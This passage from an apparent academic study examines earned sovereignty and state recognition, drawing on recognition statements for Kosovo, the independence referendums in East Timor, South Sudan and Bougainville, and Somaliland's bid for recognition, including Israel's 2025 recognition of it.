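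Governments that recognised Kosovo gave more varied reasons. In *The politics of recognition*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, Poghosyan (2018) analysed 85 official statements from 87 states, including Taiwan. The sample did not cover all 114 recognitions Kosovo then claimed because some texts were unavailable. Presidents, ministers or ambassadors made the statements shortly before or after recognition. Where no official text existed, Poghosyan used press reports.

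Poghosyan used qualitative content analysis, assigning passages of text to themes. Four themes came from legal theory and the rest from the statements themselves. Poghosyan then counted how many states had used each theme, and a state could count towards several.

| Theme | States | What the theme covers |
|---|---|---|
| Elements of earned sovereignty | 36 | Democracy and minority rights, the Ahtisaari plan, foreign supervision, exhausted negotiations |
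| Regional peace and stability | 31 | Independence or recognition as a way to stabilise the Balkans |
| Popular sovereignty | 17 | Self-determination or the will of Kosovo's people |
| The position of others | 17 | Agreement with allies or other states |
| EU and NATO perspective | 15 | The region's future in the two organisations |
| Remedial secession | 10 | Serbian abuses, or the lack of any alternative to independence |
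| Accepted legal practice | 8 | International law in general, or the advisory opinion |
| Unique case | 7 | Kosovo sets no precedent |
| Religious ties | 3 | Shared religion |
| No reason given | 19 | The bare fact of recognition |

Poghosyan identifies earned sovereignty, regional stability and the EU and NATO perspective as main themes, although two others were slightly more common than the EU and NATO perspective. Bolton and Visoka found a similar result in an earlier count. Of the 40 statements they analysed, 25 cited regional peace and security, and 23 cited some element of earned sovereignty.

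Breaking down the largest category weakens the apparent support for the idea that a territory can win recognition by governing well. Eight of Poghosyan's 36 states mentioned the exhaustion of negotiations, which has nothing to do with the quality of Kosovo's government. Seventeen mentioned supervision after independence, which a territory needs if others doubt that it can govern well alone.

The largest group, 27 states, referred to democracy, human rights or the protection of minorities, but Poghosyan's count does not separate praise from hope. Albania praised Kosovo's commitment to a multi-ethnic society. Australia reminded Kosovo to give priority to minority rights, Iceland expected it to keep its promises, and Turkey said that human rights and pluralism "should be promoted" there. Most of these governments recognised Kosovo for what it had promised, and few credited it with something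 it had already done. The Dominican Republic congratulated Kosovo on its democratic institutions, and the United States noted those built since 1999. In Bolton and Visoka's count, nine of the forty statements cited Kosovo's capacity for statehood, while 17 cited its acceptance of supervision and the Ahtisaari plan.

Very few of the states that recognized Kosovo mentioned Serbian abuses, although the legal argument for earned sovereignty starts from them. Poghosyan found four that did, and Bolton and Visoka found five. Governments may have avoided the subject because it suggests a right that other oppressed groups could claim, whereas groups outside the Balkans could not use an argument about stability in the region.

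### Reasons and decisions

Poghosyan declined to judge whether the stated reasons were sincere, and treated them as ways of presenting recognition to the public. The timing suggests that the leading governments decided on recognition before they settled on reasons for it. The United States had settled its position by July 2007, seven months before Kosovo declared independence. In December it joined several European governments in announcing that negotiations were exhausted, and the press was already forecasting a declaration. The United States, Britain and France recognised Kosovo on 18 February 2008, the day after its deputies voted for independence.

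All governments could look at the same record, but they disagreed on whether to recognise Kosovo, largely along the lines of existing alliances. By October 2010, 85 per cent of NATO's members had recognised it. Only 17 of the 57 members of the Organisation of the Islamic Conference had done so, although most Kosovo Albanians are Muslims and many observers had expected Arab states in particular to support them.

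Some states were unusually frank about why they recognized Kosovo. Italy said that its 2,600 soldiers there, and the 200 civilian staff it was about to send, needed the political and diplomatic cover of recognition. Portugal, which waited until October 2008, said that international law could not solve a political problem. Kuwait said that it had waited for the Court's opinion, and Oman also cited the opinion, though the Court had not ruled on recognition.

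The evidence suggests that Kosovo's promises affected the terms on which western governments recognised it. Belgium made respect for the Ahtisaari plan a condition of recognition, and Denmark called Kosovo's commitment to the plan vital. To win American and European support, Kosovo's leaders delayed their declaration of independence and accepted a foreign supervisor with power over their laws. Without those concessions, recognition might have come later and from fewer governments. But the governments' decision to recognise Kosovo at all owed more to their alliances, their troops in Kosovo and their fear of renewed violence.

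Refusals to recognise Kosovo were not reliably based on principle either. Russia defended Serbia's territorial integrity throughout 2007, but in August 2008 it recognised Georgia's breakaway regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia. In 2014 it cited Kosovo as a precedent when it annexed Crimea.

### A unique case and five worried governments

Ahtisaari wrote that Kosovo was "a unique case that demands a unique solution" and created no precedent. He based this on the Security Council's arrangements in Resolution 1244. A draft resolution that the journalist Rettman published in part calls Kosovo "a special case", and the declaration of independence contains similar language. The United States also cited Yugoslavia's break-up and ethnic cleansing as special circumstances. Canada gave similar reasons and distinguished Kosovo from Quebec.

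Bolton and Visoka write that most supporters of Kosovo's independence insist that its case is unique. Poghosyan found this claim in only seven states' recognition statements. Governments may have made it more often outside those statements, or the most powerful governments may have made it most prominently.

The claim that Kosovo is unique is trivially true, since no other territory has the same history, but it is less convincing as an argument about precedent. Bolton and Visoka borrow a distinction from the political scientist Bruno Coppieters between a unique case and an exception. An exception departs from a general rule for a reason, and anyone else with the same reason can invoke it. A unique case rests on no principle, so others cannot invoke it. Calling Kosovo unique therefore suited governments worried about separatists, but it undercut earned sovereignty. If Kosovo deserved recognition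 because it had built democratic institutions and protected minorities, then another territory that did the same would deserve it too, and governments that called Kosovo unique were declining to offer recognition on those terms.

The claim did not persuade the five European Union members that still refuse recognition.

- Spain faces independence movements in Catalonia and the Basque Country.
- Cyprus has had no control over its north since Turkey invaded in 1974. Turkish Cypriots declared a state there in 1983 that only Turkey recognises, and Turkey was also among the first to recognise Kosovo.
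- Greece supports Cyprus and has long been friendly with Serbia.
- Romania has a large Hungarian minority, and also worries about Transnistria, a breakaway region of neighbouring Moldova.
- Slovakia has a large Hungarian minority along its southern border.

Fear of separatism at home cannot fully explain why some states refuse to recognise Kosovo. Britain, Belgium and Canada recognised it despite strong movements in Scotland, Flanders and Quebec, while Romania and Slovakia have not, though neither has a comparable movement. The fear is easy to understand in Cyprus, where a foreign-backed entity already governs part of the territory and wants the same recognition.

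Later events support some of this fear. Crimea's parliament cited the advisory opinion when it declared independence in March 2014, a week before Russia annexed the peninsula, and Catalan separatists cited it in 2017. Russia could also point to Kosovo when western governments criticised it. But no state recognised Catalonia, and only a few accept that Crimea belongs to Russia.

The five refusals have had larger consequences for Kosovo itself, because the European Union must act unanimously to admit a member and any one of the five can keep Kosovo out. Since 2012 the Union has attached a footnote to Kosovo's name in official texts, stating that the name does not prejudge its status. Kosovo applied for membership in December 2022, but it might satisfy every requirement on courts, markets and minorities and still be refused, as Macedonia was refused recognition in January 1992.

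### Standards after status

The steering group of 25 governments ended the supervision of Kosovo on 10 September 2012, after four and a half years, having found that Kosovo had substantially carried out the Ahtisaari plan. Most of the evidence for this was in legal texts or came from south of the river Ibar. Kosovo had written the minority guarantees and the ban on union with another state into its constitution, and had created new Serb-majority municipalities, where many Serbs now voted and held office. North of the river, however, Serbia still paid for the institutions, and in an unofficial referendum that February more than 99 per cent of those voting had rejected Kosovo's authority.

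The steering group could therefore end supervision only by judging Kosovo's government on what it had done in the places it controlled. Waiting for the north would have let Serbia prolong the supervision, just as the Serb boycott had obstructed the old standards. But when the supervisor left, the hardest part of the plan was unfinished, and nobody still had the power to annul a law.

The European Union took over the task through a dialogue between Serbia and Kosovo. In the Brussels Agreement of April 2013, Serbia agreed to merge its police and courts in northern Kosovo into Kosovo's system. In return, Kosovo agreed to an association of Serb-majority municipalities with full overview of economic development, education, health and planning. Each side also agreed not to block the other's progress towards the Union. Both wanted something from the Union, and Serbia hoped to open membership talks,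 which began in January 2014.

Kosovo has still not set up the association. The two governments agreed on its main features in August 2015, but that December Kosovo's Constitutional Court found that several of them conflicted with the constitution. The ruling did not release Kosovo from its obligation to create the association. Albin Kurti, who has led most of Kosovo's governments since 2020, opposes an association with executive powers. He fears it would become another Republika Srpska, the Serb entity in Bosnia whose leaders have often paralysed the central state. European mediators presented a draft statute in October 2023, which Kosovo did not adopt.

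Kurti's fear has some basis, since the association would link municipalities that Belgrade can influence. But Kosovo's parliament ratified the agreement, and the Court's ruling left room for a version that complies with the constitution. Serbia has also broken its commitments. In 2023 the two governments accepted a further European plan under which Serbia was to stop opposing Kosovo's admission to international organisations, but Serbia continued to oppose it.

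The most serious confrontation came in 2023. Serb mayors in the north had resigned in November 2022, and Serbs boycotted the elections to replace them. Turnout was about 3.5 per cent. In May, Kosovo's police escorted the Albanian winners into the municipal buildings, and protesters injured dozens of NATO soldiers in clashes outside. The European Union blamed Kosovo's government for escalating the crisis and suspended high-level visits and part of its financial aid, calling the measures temporary and reversible.

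The mayors had legally won their elections, as Kurti pointed out, but with so few votes that the Union could fairly doubt whether installing them by force served local self-government. Its neutrality was harder to defend after September, when armed Serbs killed a Kosovo police officer near the village of Banjska. A senior politician from the main Serb party in Kosovo, which has close ties to Belgrade, had organised the attack, yet the Union did not impose similar measures on Serbia.

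The European Union began to lift its measures against Kosovo in 2025. Serbs took part in the local elections that October, and in December, after Serb mayors had taken office in the north, the European Commission announced an end to the remaining restrictions. This was a fairly effective form of conditionality, since the demand was limited and the Union could deliver the reward. The Union cannot credibly promise the larger reward of membership while five of its members do not recognize Kosovo as a state.

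The association has also held up Kosovo's admission to the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly voted by a large majority in April 2024 to admit Kosovo, but the member governments left the question off their agenda in May because France and Germany wanted Kosovo to act on the association first. More than sixteen years after independence, foreign governments were still setting conditions about Serbs for the next advance in Kosovo's status.

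### New recognitions and withdrawals

Kosovo reportedly gained four new recognitions in 2025 and none in 2026 up to 9 November. Kenya recognised Kosovo in March 2025, and Syria followed in October, after its new president met Kosovo's president and the Saudi crown prince in Riyadh. Kosovo belongs to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, so it has overcome one of the economic obstacles that Ahtisaari described. To join the UN, it would need a recommendation from the Security Council, where Russia and China have vetoes.

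The total is disputed because Serbia has been persuading governments to withdraw recognition. Suriname was the first to do so, in October 2017, and Serbia now says that more than two dozen states have withdrawn. Kosovo rejects many of these claims. Guinea-Bissau shows why outsiders find it hard to keep count. It recognised Kosovo in January 2011. Serbia announced in November 2017 that Guinea-Bissau had withdrawn recognition, but in February 2018 Kosovo produced a new note stating that the withdrawal had no effect. Poghosyan put Guinea-Bissau back among the recognising states in the last stages of the thesis.

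The legal force of a withdrawal is doubtful. Under Article 6 of the Montevideo Convention, recognition is "unconditional and irrevocable", and on the declaratory theory a state does not stop existing when another government changes its opinion. Withdrawals still reduce Kosovo's support in international organisations, where it has lost some votes narrowly. In 2015 it fell three votes short of joining UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. Serbia thought its campaign for withdrawals valuable enough to bargain with, and in September 2020 it agreed in Washington to suspend the campaign for a year in exchange for a pause in Kosovo's applications to international bodies.

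In a 2025 study of derecognition, Gëzim Visoka, Bolton's co-author in 2010, argues that withdrawals depend less on whether a state still meets the criteria for statehood than on the interests of the withdrawing government and the diplomacy of the parent state. Sierra Leone's case fits his argument well. In 2008 it was the only African state in Poghosyan's sample to mention minority rights, and it welcomed Kosovo's commitment to the Ahtisaari plan. In March 2020 Serbia announced that Sierra Leone had withdrawn its recognition. By then Kosovo had written the plan's guarantees into its constitution and completed its supervised independence.

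## East Timor, South Sudan and Bougainville: status decided by referendum

Negotiators promised the people of East Timor, South Sudan and Bougainville a vote on their status, whereas in Kosovo foreign governments decided when the territory was ready to discuss it. The literature on earned sovereignty counts all three votes as examples of the doctrine, and Williams credits it with structuring East Timor's separation from Indonesia and South Sudan's from Sudan. But the quality of government did not decide status in any of the three. East Timor and South Sudan became independent because their people voted for it and the parent state accepted the result. Bougainville's people also voted for independence, almost unanimously, but Papua New Guinea's parliament refused to ratify the result on 2 December 2026.

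| Territory | Vote for independence | Conduct required before the vote | The parent state's answer | UN membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Timor | 78.5 per cent, August 1999 | None | Indonesia gave up its claim in October 1999 | September 2002 |
| South Sudan | 98.8 per cent, January 2011 | None | Sudan accepted the result in February 2011 | July 2011 |
| Bougainville | 97.7 per cent, November and December 2019 | Weapons disposal and good governance, which could affect only the date | Parliament voted 81 to 25 against ratification in December 2026 | None |

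### East Timor: independence before institutions

Indonesia invaded East Timor, a Portuguese colony, in December 1975 and annexed it the following year. The UN never accepted the annexation and kept the territory on its list of colonies. Resolution 1514 therefore covered the Timorese, and under it a colony did not have to prove that it was ready for independence. This legal protection helped them little while Indonesia's army occupied East Timor and President Suharto refused to give it up.

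Suharto fell in 1998 during a financial crisis. In January 1999 his successor, B. J. Habibie, offered to let East Timor separate if its people rejected autonomy within Indonesia. The UN organised the vote on 30 August, and nearly 99 per cent of registered voters took part. When the UN announced that voters had rejected autonomy, militias backed by the Indonesian army burned much of the territory. They killed well over a thousand people that year and drove about a quarter of a million into Indonesian West Timor. Under heavy pressure from foreign governments and lenders, Habibie agreed to admit an Australian-led force, which landed on 20 September. Indonesia's legislature gave up the country's claim to East Timor in October, and within a week the Security Council put the territory under UN administration.

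That administration had the same sweeping powers as UNMIK, but unlike UNMIK it knew it was preparing the territory for independence. Voters elected an assembly in August 2001, the assembly adopted a constitution in March 2002, and in April voters chose Xanana Gusmão, a former guerrilla leader, as president. Independence followed on 20 May. Hooper and Williams write that East Timor gained recognition and a UN seat after "successfully meeting certain benchmarks". The benchmarks did come first, but they determined only the date of independence. If the assembly had spent another year on the constitution, independence would have come a year later, because nobody was proposing to return the territory to Indonesia or keep it under the UN permanently.

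Michael Steiner presented Kosovo's benchmarks to the Security Council less than four weeks before East Timor's independence. The main difference between the two cases was that Indonesia had given up its claim to East Timor, while Belgrade still claimed Kosovo.

The new state was fragile. Early in 2006 several hundred soldiers, mostly from the west of the country, left their barracks and complained that officers from the east discriminated against them. The army's commander dismissed nearly 600 men, more than a third of the force. In April and May soldiers, police and armed civilians fought one another in the capital, Dili. On 25 May soldiers shot dead eight unarmed police officers who were leaving their headquarters under UN escort. Nearly forty people died in the crisis and about 150,000 fled their homes. The government asked Australia, New Zealand, Malaysia and Portugal for troops, and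 the prime minister, Mari Alkatiri, resigned in June.

The UN arguably left too soon, withdrawing its last peacekeepers in 2005 after setting up both the army and the police in a hurry. But tougher benchmarks before 2002 would have required the UN to assess forces it had created, the same conflict of interest that weakened UNMIK's assessments in Kosovo. Outsiders were also able to help without withholding independence. The Timorese government invited foreign soldiers back and accepted a new UN mission, which took charge of policing for several years and left at the end of 2012. East Timor built most of its record of stable government after it became a state. It has changed governments through elections, and in October 2025 it joined the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

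### South Sudan: a fixed date

South Sudan's independence also depended on a promised referendum. Northern and southern Sudan had fought two civil wars, and about two million people died in the second, mostly from hunger and disease. In January 2005 the government in Khartoum and the main southern rebel group, the Sudan People's Liberation Movement, signed the Comprehensive Peace Agreement. It gave the south six years of autonomy, followed by a referendum.

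During those years the south had its own legislature, executive and courts, half the revenue from southern oil and, unusually for an autonomous region, its own army. It could not make treaties or seek recognition. A commission with northern, southern and foreign members monitored how both sides carried out the agreement. Williams concedes that both sides often missed the agreement's benchmarks and completed many important steps only in the last weeks before the vote or put them off altogether. The vote went ahead on schedule even though some matters, including the disputed border area of Abyei, were still unsettled.

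The agreement came closer to testing the parent state. Both parties promised to make unity attractive to southerners, who would then vote on whether to stay in Sudan. Khartoum did little to persuade them, and they voted to leave. Sudan's government was one of the first to accept the result. South Sudan declared independence on 9 July 2011 and joined the UN five days later.

This met the doctrine's broad definition of earned sovereignty, but the south had not earned sovereignty in the ordinary sense, by governing well. It had fought Khartoum to a stalemate, obtained a date for a referendum and waited for the vote.

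On 15 December 2013 fighting broke out in the capital, Juba, between soldiers loyal to President Salva Kiir and supporters of Riek Machar, whom Kiir had dismissed as vice-president that July. Government forces there killed civilians from Machar's ethnic group, the Nuer. The army split largely along ethnic lines, and Nuer fighters massacred civilians in other towns. By one widely used estimate, the war had caused nearly 400,000 deaths by 2018, when the two leaders signed their second peace agreement.

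### Would standards have prevented the civil war?

One argument for conditions is that the warning signs were visible well before 2011. In 2006 the southern army absorbed rival militias without really merging them, so many units still answered to their old commanders. Fighting between southern communities killed about 2,500 people in 2009. The government relied almost entirely on oil money and could not account for much of it. In 2012 Kiir wrote to dozens of current and former officials asking them to return some $4 billion that he believed had been stolen. Conditions on army reform and public accounts would have targeted these problems while foreign governments still had something that southern leaders wanted.

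The main argument against conditions is that delaying the referendum could have restarted the war with Khartoum. A peace agreement in 1972 gave the south autonomy, and the second civil war began in 1983, the year President Jaafar Nimeiri abolished it. Southerners would have taken a postponed referendum as another betrayal, and they still had an army to fight with. Khartoum would also have had a reason to make the south fail, and more violent means of doing so than the Serbs in Kosovo, who could obstruct the standards by not taking part. It had armed southern militias during the war and could have done so again, then pointed to the violence as proof that the south was not ready.

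It is also unclear what an examiner would have found. Until 2011 southern leaders had a common enemy and a referendum to protect, which gave them reason to suppress their quarrels. Kiir and Machar worked together uneasily throughout the interim period. An examiner in 2010 might have found a corrupt but united leadership, and independence then removed much of what united it. The League of Nations had faced a similar difficulty with Iraq.

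Making the referendum depend on standards would probably have been a mistake. The risk of a new war was immediate, and another two or three years would have been unlikely to turn a coalition of militias into a national army. Foreign governments could still have made military assistance and budget support conditional on a single army payroll and audited oil accounts, before and after independence, without delaying the vote. If they neglected southern institutions, as Williams and two colleagues argued in 2015, then the south needed more help and closer scrutiny during the six years before the vote, and neither required a test at the end.

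### Bougainville: conditions on the date of a vote

Bougainville is a group of islands with roughly 350,000 people, about 1,000 kilometres east of the mainland of Papua New Guinea. Its leaders declared independence on 1 September 1975, two weeks before Papua New Guinea became independent from Australia, but no state recognised it. Much of Bougainville's grievance concerned Panguna, a huge copper and gold mine. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Bougainville supplied about 44 per cent of Papua New Guinea's export earnings between independence and the mine's closure in 1989, but received only 2 per cent of the profits. Anger over the money and the environmental damage grew into a war that killed about 15,000 people and ended in 1998.

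The Bougainville Peace Agreement of 2001 postponed the question of independence by giving Bougainville autonomy at once and a referendum later, with the final decision left to Papua New Guinea's parliament. Parliament wrote these terms into the national constitution in 2002. The referendum had to take place between ten and fifteen years after the election of the first autonomous government, which meant between 2015 and 2020. In choosing the date, the two governments had to consider whether former fighters had disposed of their weapons and whether Bougainville's government met internationally accepted standards of good governance.

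Bad conduct could delay Bougainville's referendum by up to five years but could not cancel it. This condition was much gentler than Kosovo's, and in one respect better designed, because it had a fixed end point, which Kosovo's "standards before status" policy lacked for its first year and a half. Former fighters handed over many of their weapons under UN supervision, although a few armed factions stayed outside the process. The governments twice postponed the 2019 vote, by about five months in all, mainly because of problems with funding and the electoral roll.

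The weakness of the arrangement was that Bougainville earned only a non-binding vote by disarming and governing acceptably. Hooper and Williams thought it "reasonable to assume" that Papua New Guinea's government and the mediators hoped self-government would reduce the demand for independence. It had not done so after fourteen years. Turnout was about 87 per cent, and more than forty voters chose independence for every one who chose greater autonomy.

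### Seven years of talks

The constitution required the two governments to consult each other about the result before taking it to parliament. They spent much of the next five years arguing about what parliament was supposed to do. Bougainville's leaders wanted it to endorse the people's choice, while Prime Minister James Marape insisted that parliament was free to decide.

Bougainville meanwhile set itself six benchmarks for "independence-readiness". In 2023 communities discussed how they could help to meet them, and the *2023 BTD community dialogue report* (2024) records their answers about law and order, good governance and economic activity. Unlike the people of Kosovo, Bougainvilleans had already chosen independence when they held these discussions.

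In March 2025, before a round of talks, a forum of Bougainville's leaders announced that the territory would become independent on 1 September 2027, the anniversary of the 1975 declaration. President Ishmael Toroama, a former rebel commander, told Marape that Bougainville had done its part and it was now Marape's turn. Marape replied that economic independence had to come before political independence, according to RNZ's *Bougainville needs 'serious conversation' about its economic readiness*.

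The two leaders signed a compromise that June, with Jerry Mateparae, a former governor-general of New Zealand, as moderator. In the *Melanesian Agreement between the Governments of Papua New Guinea and Bougainville* (Autonomous Bougainville Government, 2025), Papua New Guinea recognised independence as "the legitimate choice of the Bougainville people", and Bougainville accepted parliament's role under the constitution. Both promised to accept parliament's decision "in the first instance" and to hold further consultations "if required and agreed". Each side could therefore sign without giving up its position, because Marape could point to the promise to accept the decision and Toroama could point out that "in the first instance" left room for a later one.

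Persico's *Bougainville sets out full three-stage proposal for independence by 2030* reports that Toroama presented a final position in June 2026, under which Bougainville would prepare until 1 September 2027, begin full self-government that day, and become independent in 2030. Some news reports still give 2027 as the year of independence, but under the current plan it is the start of an intermediate stage.

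In the same week, Marape's party offered a fifteen-year transition regardless of what parliament decided. Bougainville would have to raise at least 70 per cent of its annual budget from its own revenue over five years, keep the peace, and eliminate armed violence and factionalism. According to NBC PNG's *PM Marape*, the two governments agreed in August that Bougainville would receive all locally generated revenue, including taxes on fishing, mining, forestry and land, by the end of 2026. Parliament took up the referendum result later that month.

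### Parliament's refusal

Ratification needed 89 votes, three-quarters of parliament's 118 members. According to Islands Business' *PNG parliament rejects Bougainville independence vote*, the government set that threshold. The leader of the opposition objected that it set the vote up for failure. The threshold did not affect the result, because the 25 supporters were less than a quarter of those voting and would also have lost under a simple majority.

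The debate ran over several sittings. Lowy Institute's *Bougainville independence* describes opinions ranging from firm opposition, to support tempered by doubts about Bougainville's readiness, to strong backing in recognition of the war and the peace agreement. Marape told members to vote their conscience but said he had a duty to uphold the country's unity. Hürriyet Daily News' *PNG rejects independence for Bougainville region* attributes the expected refusal to fears of setting a precedent for other restless regions and losing Bougainville's minerals.

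Conduct was part of the argument, but probably not the main part. If most members had objected only that Bougainville was not ready, parliament could have looked for a way to approve independence for a later date, subject to benchmarks. Instead, it rejected the result, and Marape proposed bringing the question back after fifteen years of self-government. Good conduct during those years would earn Bougainville only another vote in the same parliament. The first version of Kosovo's policy had the same defect.

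The economic benchmark is also hard to meet. A small island economy is unlikely to raise 70 per cent of its government's budget without a large new source of income, and the obvious source is the Panguna mine. Bougainville is working with an Indian company, Lloyds Metals, to reopen it, but some residents oppose any return to mining, and resentment over Panguna helped to cause the war. The quickest way to meet Marape's condition on revenue could therefore endanger his condition on peace.

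Marape has a point about money. A state that cannot pay its teachers and nurses will not be very independent, and Bougainville's own finance minister, Albert Punghau, has said that the vote must be matched by "fiscal readiness". But Papua New Guinea has not kept all its promises. The Lowy Institute's *Bougainville's independence deadline exposes peace agreement gaps* lists parts of the 2001 agreement that have not been carried out, including a fair division of fishing revenue, five-yearly reviews of Bougainville's finances and a panel of experts to advise on its capacity to take on new powers. The two governments are still arguing over funding that the constitution requires. Papua New Guinea now wants to measure Bougainville's financial strength without having completed some of the arrangements meant to build it, and no one has the authority to assess Papua New Guinea's own performance.

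After the vote, Marape called parliament's refusal "a vote of love" and offered to transfer the remaining powers available under the constitution. Earlier in the year Toroama had dismissed the idea of revisiting the question, which he said had been "asked, answered, and sealed in ink and blood". His response to the vote was milder. He said parliament's decision was not the final answer, promised to keep pursuing independence within the existing legal framework, and asked people to stay calm, according to PINA's *President Toroama vows to pursue Bougainvillle independence after PNG Parliament vote* (2026). Islands Business' *MP urges calm after PNG rejects Bougainville vote* reports that Timothy Masiu, who represents South Bougainville in the national parliament, condemned online threats against people from other parts of the country.

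### What the parent state's consent settles

Neither Indonesia nor Sudan gave up territory as a reward for good government. In 1999 the East Timorese had no government of their own that anyone could assess. President Habibie wanted to end a dispute that had damaged Indonesia's standing abroad for more than two decades, and many Indonesian officials expected to win the vote. Sudan had failed to defeat the south in two wars, and the United States had offered to take Sudan off its list of state sponsors of terrorism if it respected the referendum.

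Once the parent state had agreed, recognition was easy. Other governments could welcome the new state without encouraging separatists at home, because any secession from them would still need their own consent. Kosovo, by contrast, is still outside the UN because Serbia refuses to agree and Russia backs Serbia with its veto. Eritrea shows even more plainly how little conduct matters once the parent state agrees. In April 1993 it voted to leave Ethiopia, with the approval of the new government in Addis Ababa. It joined the UN the next month and has not held a national election since.

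Control on the ground may matter more than consent, which may only formalize a defeat that has already happened. This explains Sudan fairly well, but not Serbia, which lost control of most of Kosovo in 1999 and has refused to accept its independence ever since. A parent state can hold out for a long time if a permanent member of the Security Council supports it or if it faces little pressure. Indonesia had no such support in September 1999 and was under intense pressure. Papua New Guinea is under little pressure, partly because Bougainville has been peaceful.

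South Sudan kept its army throughout the interim period, and Khartoum knew that cancelling the referendum would probably mean war. Bougainville's fighters gave up many of their weapons under the peace agreement, and Papua New Guinea's parliament could reject their vote at less risk. Disarming was still worthwhile because it helped end a war that had killed a large share of Bougainville's population, and East Timor shows that a territory can win independence without a strong army if outsiders intervene. But earned sovereignty was supposed to give armed movements a better option than fighting, and movements elsewhere have less reason to disarm if doing so brings only a vote that the parent state may ignore.

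Bougainville's leaders have signalled that they might proceed to independence without Papua New Guinea's consent. They would then have to persuade other governments to recognise Bougainville on its government's record, though states have usually looked first at whether the parent state agrees. For now they are working to finish preparations for self-government by 30 June 2027. On Marape's timetable, Papua New Guinea's parliament would next consider independence in the early 2040s, about forty years after the peace agreement.

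## Somaliland: self-government offered as a case for recognition

Somaliland, in the north-west of Somalia, has governed itself since 1991 and has long asked other states to recognise it without Somalia's consent. One of its main arguments is its record in government. It has held competitive elections for more than two decades and has been far more peaceful than the rest of Somalia. On 26 December 2025 Israel became the first UN member to recognise it, and in early December 2026 Israel was still the only one known to have done so. Israel's conflict with the Houthi movement in Yemen explains the decision better than Somaliland's elections do.

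### A good record, usually late

Somaliland's case rests on its history as well as its conduct. The territory was a British protectorate until June 1960, when it became independent for five days before uniting with the former Italian colony to the south. In 1988 the Somali dictator Siad Barre answered a northern rebellion by bombing the cities of the Isaaq, the north's largest clan. Estimates of the dead range from about 50,000 to 200,000, the figure McPherson-Smith and Frazer give in *The Kosovo Conditions and the Case for American Unilateral Recognition of Somaliland*. After Barre fell in 1991, the rebels declared independence within the old colonial borders.

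At first Somaliland kept the peace by consensus. *The Paradox of Progress* (Hoehne and Norman, 2026) describes how clan elders mediated between former enemies and chose the members of the new institutions, so that every group had a share it could accept. They did this with very little money and no UN administration. In 2001 voters approved a constitution that introduced political parties. The opposition candidate lost the 2003 presidential election by about 80 votes on the first official count and eventually accepted the result. Two years later opposition parties won a majority in the lower house of parliament.

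| Vote | Due | Held | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 2008 | June 2010 | The opposition candidate beat the incumbent, who left office |
| President | 2015 | November 2017 | The governing party's new candidate won |
| Lower house | 2010 | May 2021 | Opposition parties won a majority |
| President | 2022 | November 2024 | The opposition candidate, Abdirahman Mohamed Abdullahi, beat the incumbent, who left office |

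Two sitting presidents have therefore lost and handed over power, which is rare in the region. But every vote in the table took place at least two years late, and the lower house elected in 2005 for five years sat for almost sixteen. The upper house, a chamber of clan elders that has never been elected by popular vote, repeatedly extended the terms of presidents and the lower house as well as its own. In August 2022 security forces killed at least five people during protests against the latest delay.

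### Las Anod

Somaliland's record suffered most in the east, where many people never wanted to leave Somalia. The Dhulbahante, the main clan around the city of Las Anod, had sided with Barre in the civil war. Somaliland's army took the city by force in 2007. In December 2022 security forces, including a unit that Britain had trained, fired on demonstrators in the city and killed or injured several dozen. World Politics Review's *Somaliland's Case for International Recognition Is Getting Complicated* reports that some of the clan's traditional leaders then called for the city to rejoin Somalia. Fighting lasted from February to August 2023, when the insurgents drove the army out of roughly a third of the territory Somaliland claims. Las Anod is now the capital of a new state within Somalia.

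Hoehne and Norman partly blame the elections. The Isaaq make up about two-thirds of the population and lead all the parties, and voters mostly follow their clan, so the government is Isaaq-led whichever party wins. The older system of clan representation guaranteed smaller groups a share. Foreign money widened the gap, because investors, mainly Emirati, put hundreds of millions of dollars into the port of Berbera and its road to Ethiopia, and that money went to Isaaq areas. Hoehne and Norman conclude that the democratic reforms and foreign interest that made recognition thinkable also turned Somaliland into a "single-clan state".

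The elections probably deepened the east's rejection of Somaliland rather than causing it, since by Hoehne and Norman's own account few people outside the Isaaq supported independence in 1991. Even so, Las Anod counts heavily against a claim based on good government. In Kosovo the UN gave the most weight to how the majority treated minorities. By that test Somaliland would do well on institutions but badly on its conduct in the east.

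### The African Union looks and waits

Western governments have generally said that African states should decide first whether to recognise Somaliland. In 2005, when Somaliland's record looked better than it does now, the African Union sent a fact-finding mission led by the deputy head of its commission, Patrick Mazimhaka. The mission found that Somaliland and Somalia had never properly ratified their 1960 union and that the union had worked badly. It called Somaliland's case historically unique, argued that members need not fear a flood of similar claims, and recommended finding a special way to deal with the case. Somaliland applied for membership that December.

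The African Union never decided on the application. Its members accept the borders they inherited from colonial rule, and several face separatists of their own. Somalia is also a member, and recognising Somaliland would have undermined the new transitional government that foreign mediators had helped Somalia form in 2004. The organisation also had a discouraging precedent. When its predecessor admitted Western Sahara in the 1980s, Morocco left in protest and stayed away for more than thirty years.

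Somaliland replies that it respects colonial borders, because it claims only those of the British protectorate. The mission accepted much of that argument. But the argument depends on the borders Somaliland had in 1960, and would be just as good if Somaliland were a dictatorship. Even the most sympathetic official report on Somaliland therefore relied mainly on its history. The border argument has also become awkward since 2023, because the people of Las Anod, who live inside the colonial border, have fought to stay in Somalia.

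African governments were unwilling to recognise Somaliland and western governments were waiting for them to act, so no government had a reason to go first, even if Somaliland held better elections.

### Israel's recognition

On 17 May 2025 President Abdullahi wrote to the leaders of all 193 UN members asking for recognition. He told the Israeli journalist Amichai Stein that only the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, replied. The Jerusalem Post's *Somaliland President Abdullahi visits Israel for first time since recognition* reports that Abdullahi went to Israel discreetly in October, two months before Israel announced its recognition.

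Netanyahu said the recognition was in the spirit of the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states established relations with Israel from 2020, and promised cooperation in farming, health and technology. His foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, contrasted Somaliland, which he described as a functioning state, with Palestine, which several western governments had recognised a few months earlier. Abdullahi wanted recognition above all, but also investment and help with water, agriculture and security.

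Somalia called the decision an attack on its sovereignty. Its president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, claimed that Somaliland had agreed to take in Palestinians from Gaza and host an Israeli base. Somaliland denied both claims. The African Union Commission's chair, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, rejected the recognition and warned of a dangerous precedent. Egypt, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and about twenty other governments condemned it, and the European Union reaffirmed Somalia's territorial integrity. At the UN Security Council, the United States defended Israel's right to recognise whom it liked but said its own policy had not changed.

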